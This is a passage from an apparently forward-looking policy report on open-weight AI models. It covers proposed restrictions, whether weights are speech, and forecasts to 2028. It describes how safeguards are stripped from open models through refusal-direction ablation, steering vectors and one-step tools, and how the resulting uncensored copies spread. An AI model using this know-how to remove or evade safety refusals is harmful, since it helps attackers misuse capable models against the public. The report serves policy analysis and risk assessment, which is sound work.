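Nvidia responded to talk of restrictions with an open letter defending open weights, and most of the AI industry signed it. OpenAI and Google added their names within days, leaving Anthropic as the only leading developer that had not signed. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, said it opposed a ban.

The letter argues on economic grounds that when many companies can build on and serve the same model, they compete on price and quality. Customers can also keep their data to themselves, adapt a model to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier. Masnick adds that restrictions would backfire because developers elsewhere would keep building on open models, which would then be Chinese. He accuses Anthropic of nominally opposing a ban while favouring limits that would remove what makes open models good.

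Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who runs open ones. Having a financial interest doesn't make either side right or wrong. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 give grounds for concern about hacking, and the letter's claims about competition and control match the reasons developers gave Mozilla for using open models.

Much of the disagreement is about what a restriction would change. If the United States alone stopped companies from publishing strong models, attackers could use Chinese ones that were nearly as good, and American businesses would have fewer suppliers to choose from. If the leading countries all held back models above some level of ability, attackers would wait longer for an uncensored copy, and software companies would have more time to fix their flaws. The second policy is better for safety, but it needs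 an agreement that doesn't exist. Neither policy would make much difference for small models that are already public.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) notes that the leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, such as the theft of their models. It proposes that any laboratory claiming this protection be required to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers who now build on Qwen or DeepSeek could then plan around American releases.

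The evaluation is the important part for safety, and its value depends on what the evaluators test. The Manhattan Institute brief notes that Chinese models have proved far easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than American ones. This difference matters to a company that serves an unmodified model to customers, but much less once someone removes the refusals. Evaluators would therefore have to test an altered version too, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A fixed schedule could also pressure them to approve a doubtful model.

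### Are model weights speech?

Any American rule requiring permission to publish weights could face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require a licence to publish. But Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

The case for First Amendment protection of weights draws on *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers likewise publish weights so that others can study and build on their work. The case against protection is that nobody can read billions of learned numbers and understand an idea from them, as people can with source code, so weights may be closer to a machine than to a text.

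Speech protection would not rule out all regulation. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech, but upheld an order under section 1201 that stopped a website from posting it, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A government could defend a limit on dangerous weights in the same way, but it would have to show that the limit didn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

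Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights count as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court said such protections require the censor to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow prompt court review. The July version of the FRONTIER Act already has some of these features. Its emergency orders expire after a fixed time, the Commerce Secretary has to justify them at a hearing, and the developer can appeal to a federal court. Courts could much more easily strike down a licensing system that let officials leave an application unanswered for months.

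## What does the modding record predict, and how far can it be trusted?

The history of modding consoles, phones and routers is a good guide to open models only where the same causes apply. The six most important differences change the forecast in different directions.

| How a model differs from a device | Effect on a forecast based on devices |
|---|---|
| The file has no signed start-up and needs no server | People remove safeguards faster, and developers can do less about it |
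| One altered copy works for everyone | Each skilled person can supply more users |
| Nobody can patch an old copy, but newer models make it less attractive | Old copies last, but someone has to keep making new ones |
| The largest models need costly hardware | Fewer people run the strongest altered models themselves |
| Users can switch to another company's model | Protecting one model achieves less |
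| The harm falls on strangers more than on the developer's sales | Developers sue less, and governments have more reason to act |

An exploit for an old console stayed useful because people still wanted that console's games, whereas an uncensored model has to compete with every later release. DwarfStar, a program that runs a few large models on expensive Macs, may drop support for a model when a better replacement arrives, and many hobbyists switch just as quickly. But an old copy keeps any dangerous ability it had, so a model that can attack a program today can still attack an unpatched copy of that program years from now.

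People who run a model themselves can only use one their hardware can handle. 10a Labs found that 41% of uncensored models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on many laptops. But 110 of the applications in its study connect to the messaging service Telegram, so people can use an uncensored model from a phone while it runs on someone else's computer. Modified consoles were different in this respect, because the owner of a modified Wii couldn't share it with thousands of strangers at once.

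People who want an uncensored model can also start from almost any company's release, whereas PlayStation 3 owners had to get past the protections on that console. Chinese models were the basis for 1% of new uncensored models in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs attributes the change mostly to how widely available Alibaba's Qwen models had become. If one developer built a safeguard that worked, many people would switch to altering a competitor's model.

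Sony and Nintendo sued modders because piracy threatened their sales, but an uncensored copy of a free model costs its developer little and may even make the model more popular. Modified diesel trucks are a closer match, because their exhaust harmed the public and the government had to act. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* calls for testing how well a model resists having its refusals removed before the model is openly released, and for placing duties on companies that run models for others.

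### What would someone have forecast in mid-2024?

In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues published their paper on the direction in a model's activations that controls refusal. Suppose someone at that time knew the history of modified devices but nothing about AI. They might have made these forecasts:

| Forecast in June 2024 | Result by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step tool will appear within 18 months | Heretic appeared after 17 | Right |
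| Different people will alter the models and package them | Only 24% of producers also redistribute | Right |
| Hobbyists and criminals will use the same tools | They do, in unknown proportions | Right |
| Copies will outlast takedowns | They have in the known cases | Right |
| Between 1% and 8% of users will take part | Nobody has counted users | Unmeasured |
| Each new release will take longer to break | Altered copies of GLM-5.3 appeared within days | Wrong |
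| Makers will sue the toolmakers | No developer appears to have done so | Wrong |

The four correct forecasts are less impressive than they look, partly because it is easy to write a forecast for 2024 when one already knows the result. The first also depends on the starting date. People had been publishing uncensored models since at least April 2023, and Heretic came 31 months after that, which is longer than any device in the record took. Someone who knew nothing about consoles could have made the second, because the largest redistributor, mradermacher, was already active in January 2024. The takedown forecast has had only a weak test, since Hugging Face has never tried to remove uncensored models as a group.

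The device record also gave no way to predict how many abliterated models there would be. According to Michigan Public, Hugging Face listed about 600 in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026.

A count of people who use uncensored models would be the most valuable missing number. Ollama might be able to produce one, as Jay Freeman did for jailbroken iPhones, because many people download models from its library. The share of its users who download an uncensored model would be the first published figure comparable to Freeman's.

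Both wrong forecasts depend on developers being in the same position as device makers, who could patch their products and had sales to protect. We can therefore put some trust in the device record as a guide to how hobbyists, packagers and websites behave, but very little in it as a guide to what developers will do.

### Did practical uses of steering appear within six months?

Goedecke doubted that steering would prove very useful, but wrote in the blog post of May 16, 2026 that if it did have practical uses, "we should find that out in the next six months". That period ended on November 16.

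Steering vectors do have some uses. In *Kimi K2.6 control vectors*, the developer gghfez shares vectors that make one of Moonshot's large models more optimistic or nihilistic, or more humble or narcissistic. When asked for a short story about a cat, the model with the nihilism vector wrote about an indifferent museum cat who expected to die without ceremony. With the optimism vector, it wrote about a young cat who befriended a widowed firefighter. The vectors can also change the colours the model picks when it designs a web page. Two other vectors, for empathy and compassion, failed the developer's tests.

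Alibaba uses steering to improve its models during training. Language models occasionally get stuck repeating themselves, but too rarely to provide many training examples. *Qwen-Scope* describes how the Qwen team strengthened the features linked to repetition to make the model repeat itself, then used the repetitive answers to train it to avoid them. People who use the finished model benefit from this training without having to steer the model themselves.

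DwarfStar's documentation suggests further uses, such as making a car-rental chatbot less likely to answer programming questions, or making a model less willing to give hacking advice, the opposite of refusal removal. There is no count of how many people have tried these uses. By July 2026 DwarfStar could also run GLM-5.2, but not steer it.

The evidence on harder tasks supports Goedecke's doubts. *Activation Steering in 2026*, Mitra's guide for practitioners, finds that steering works for refusal, sentiment and formality but fails for factual recall and complex reasoning.

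Goedecke was mostly right to be sceptical. People had found uses for steering in fiction and in training by November 16, but no use outside refusal removal had a large known audience. Goedecke was too confident in setting a six-month deadline, though, because someone can steer a model at home without leaving any public trace. A use could have become fairly popular in that time without researchers noticing.

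### Are people sharing libraries of steerable traits?

Goedecke also asked whether programs like DwarfStar would come with a "library" of features to strengthen, and whether people would rush to extract features from each new model. Some libraries already existed. Google DeepMind had released Gemma Scope 2 five months earlier, and Alibaba Cloud dates Qwen-Scope to April 2026. Another hobbyist, jukofyork, had been sharing creative-writing vectors since 2024, and gghfez counts more than 70 of them.

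The closest match to Goedecke's idea is *saklas*, a free program available by June 2026. It comes with 26 ready-made traits, including angry or calm, formal or casual, and traditional or progressive. Only one is about refusal. Users can also name a new concept, and the program generates pairs of example sentences and calculates a vector for it. They can share their vectors through Hugging Face, and apps written for Ollama can connect to the program and steer the model it runs.

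There is no sign that people are rushing to extract features from each new model, though. One reason may be that ready-made vectors save little work. When someone loads a new model in *saklas*, the program calculates all 26 vectors in a few minutes. Training a full dictionary of features takes far more computing, so few groups attempt it.

The dictionaries are also awkward for ordinary users. For six of its seven models, the Qwen team trained them on the base version, which has not yet been trained to act as a chatbot. On Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, visitors can browse *Qwen-Scope* but can't enter their own text to see which features activate.

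### Forecasts to the end of 2028

The probabilities below are this reference's own judgement. Each forecast covers the period to December 31, 2028, unless it gives another date.

| Forecast | Probability | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| For at least eight of the ten most downloaded open chat models released from January to November 2028, someone publishes an uncensored copy within seven days | 85% | Upload dates, and a test of whether the copy answers at least 80% of the harmful requests the original refused |
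| A built-in safeguard delays such a copy of one of the five strongest open models by at least 90 days | 10% | The same dates and test |
| vLLM, a program companies use to run open models for many users, supports steering without an add-on | 60% | Its release notes |
| Ollama lets users load a steering vector and adjust its strength | 30% | Its release notes |
| More than half of those who steer local models do so mainly to reduce refusals | 35% | A survey of at least 200 such people in 2028 |
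| Hugging Face bans uncensored models as a group | 15% | Its content policy |
| If it does so by June 2028, people still publish at least half as many new ones each month six months later | 80% | A count across all major sites, before and after |
| An official investigation finds that an altered open model did much of the work in a cyberattack costing over $100 million | 35% | The published findings |

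**Time to an uncensored copy.** Altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days, even though the model needs data-centre hardware, and automated tools let one person alter many models. Two possibilities lower the probability. A model with an unusual internal design could break these tools for a few weeks, or a developer might release a model that refuses so little that nobody bothers to alter it. A 90-day delay is unlikely because no published defence has survived a full set of attacks while leaving the model useful.

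**Steering in popular software.** vLLM already has much of what built-in steering requires. Ko and Chen (2026), two IBM researchers, built a steering add-on because vLLM gave users too little access to a model's activations. A second add-on, *vllm-lens*, lets users send a steering vector with each request. In March 2026 the vLLM project accepted fynnsu's *Add hidden states extraction system* (2026), which lets the program save a model's activations. Steering also requires changing them, which would take more work, and the maintainers may decide that the add-ons are good enough.

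Ollama's users mostly want a model that runs with one command. The llama.cpp request for adjustable vectors got a weak response, which suggests that few people are asking for steering. The person who made the request wanted sliders for creative writing, and a popular app with such sliders could change Ollama's priorities.

Removing refusals probably won't be the main use of steering, even though steering can do it and prompts often can't. Most people who want a model without refusals want them gone all the time, and they can download an altered model that works in any ordinary program. Steering suits people who want to adjust a trait as they go, such as the mood of a story.

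Download counts are consistent with this. In July 2026, a list of models kept by the Hugging Face user floatingtowel27 included an uncensored 12-billion-parameter model with about 202,000 downloads. Hugging Face counted 454 downloads in a month for the Kimi K2.6 style vectors. The comparison exaggerates the difference in demand, because far fewer people have the hardware to run Kimi K2.6, but it does show that people can easily get an uncensored model without steering.

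A survey would have to ask people why they steer their models, because steering for different purposes can have the same effect. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that steering vectors consistently changed how often prompts meant to trick a model succeeded. Someone who steers for a different trait may therefore weaken refusals by accident. There may be no suitable survey by 2028, which would leave the forecast unsettled.

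**Action against hosts.** 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes the best precedent, in which image models banned from Civitai moved to Hugging Face. That move was easy because Hugging Face was available. If Hugging Face banned uncensored language models, their publishers would need another site willing to store very large files, so the forecast allows for a drop of up to half.

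10a Labs calls redistributors the narrowest point in the supply because a few accounts do most of the redistributing. Closing those accounts would disrupt the supply more than removing the same number of producers. But redistributing takes only free software and some storage, so others could replace them within weeks. Their large share reflects how efficiently they work and is weak evidence of how hard they would be to replace.

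A ban would probably reduce casual use more than supply, since some people won't search for a new site. This report doesn't include a forecast of casual use because nobody could check it without a count of users. An attack traced to an uncensored model could change Hugging Face's policy quickly.

### Does growing capability make the device record irrelevant?

People who expect AI to keep improving rapidly can argue that the comparison is misleading. A modified Wii could do much the same things in 2012 as in 2008, and Nintendo's losses were limited. But altered models can do more with every release, as the rise in hacking ability from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 showed. If small models keep catching up with the frontier within about a year, a gaming computer in late 2027 could run a model about as capable as today's best hosted ones.

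On this view, the mild results so far are evidence about weak models. The share of people who take part may not matter much either, as a rough formula shows:

serious attacks ≈ users × share who want to cause serious harm × chance that they succeed

Suppose 2 million people use uncensored models and one in 10,000 wants to cause serious harm. That makes 200 people. If each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding with the model's help, the expected number of attacks is 0.2. If a better model raises that chance to 5%, the expected number rises to 10 with the same number of users. These figures are invented, but they show how a more capable model could matter more than anything we can infer about users from the device record.

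The modding record is not a sound basis for estimating how much harm an altered model could do in biology or hacking. Most of the record concerns pirated games and lost sales, and its worst physical harm came from diesel exhaust, which built up over many years. Tests of altered models before release are much better evidence for such estimates.

But the argument also depends on people removing a new model's refusals, sharing the result and keeping copies after a takedown. The device record helps predict whether they would. It is therefore a reason for alarm for anyone worried about more capable models, since it suggests that dangerous copies would spread and stay available.

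More capable models also help defenders, who often get them first. Companies can use the months before open models catch up to find and fix software flaws, as Anthropic intended when it gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview. So an attacker's chance of success may rise more slowly than models' test scores. The fixes help only if people install them, and there is no equivalent of a software update for biological threats.

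More capable AI could also undermine the forecasts about behaviour. An AI coding agent has already found a way into the Switch 2 for its user. If an agent could remove a new model's refusals on request, people would no longer need packagers to publish altered copies. Counts on Hugging Face would then miss most of the activity, and hosts would have no altered copies to take down. That could happen before the end of 2028, so the forecasts about copies and hosts are more reliable for 2027 than for 2028.
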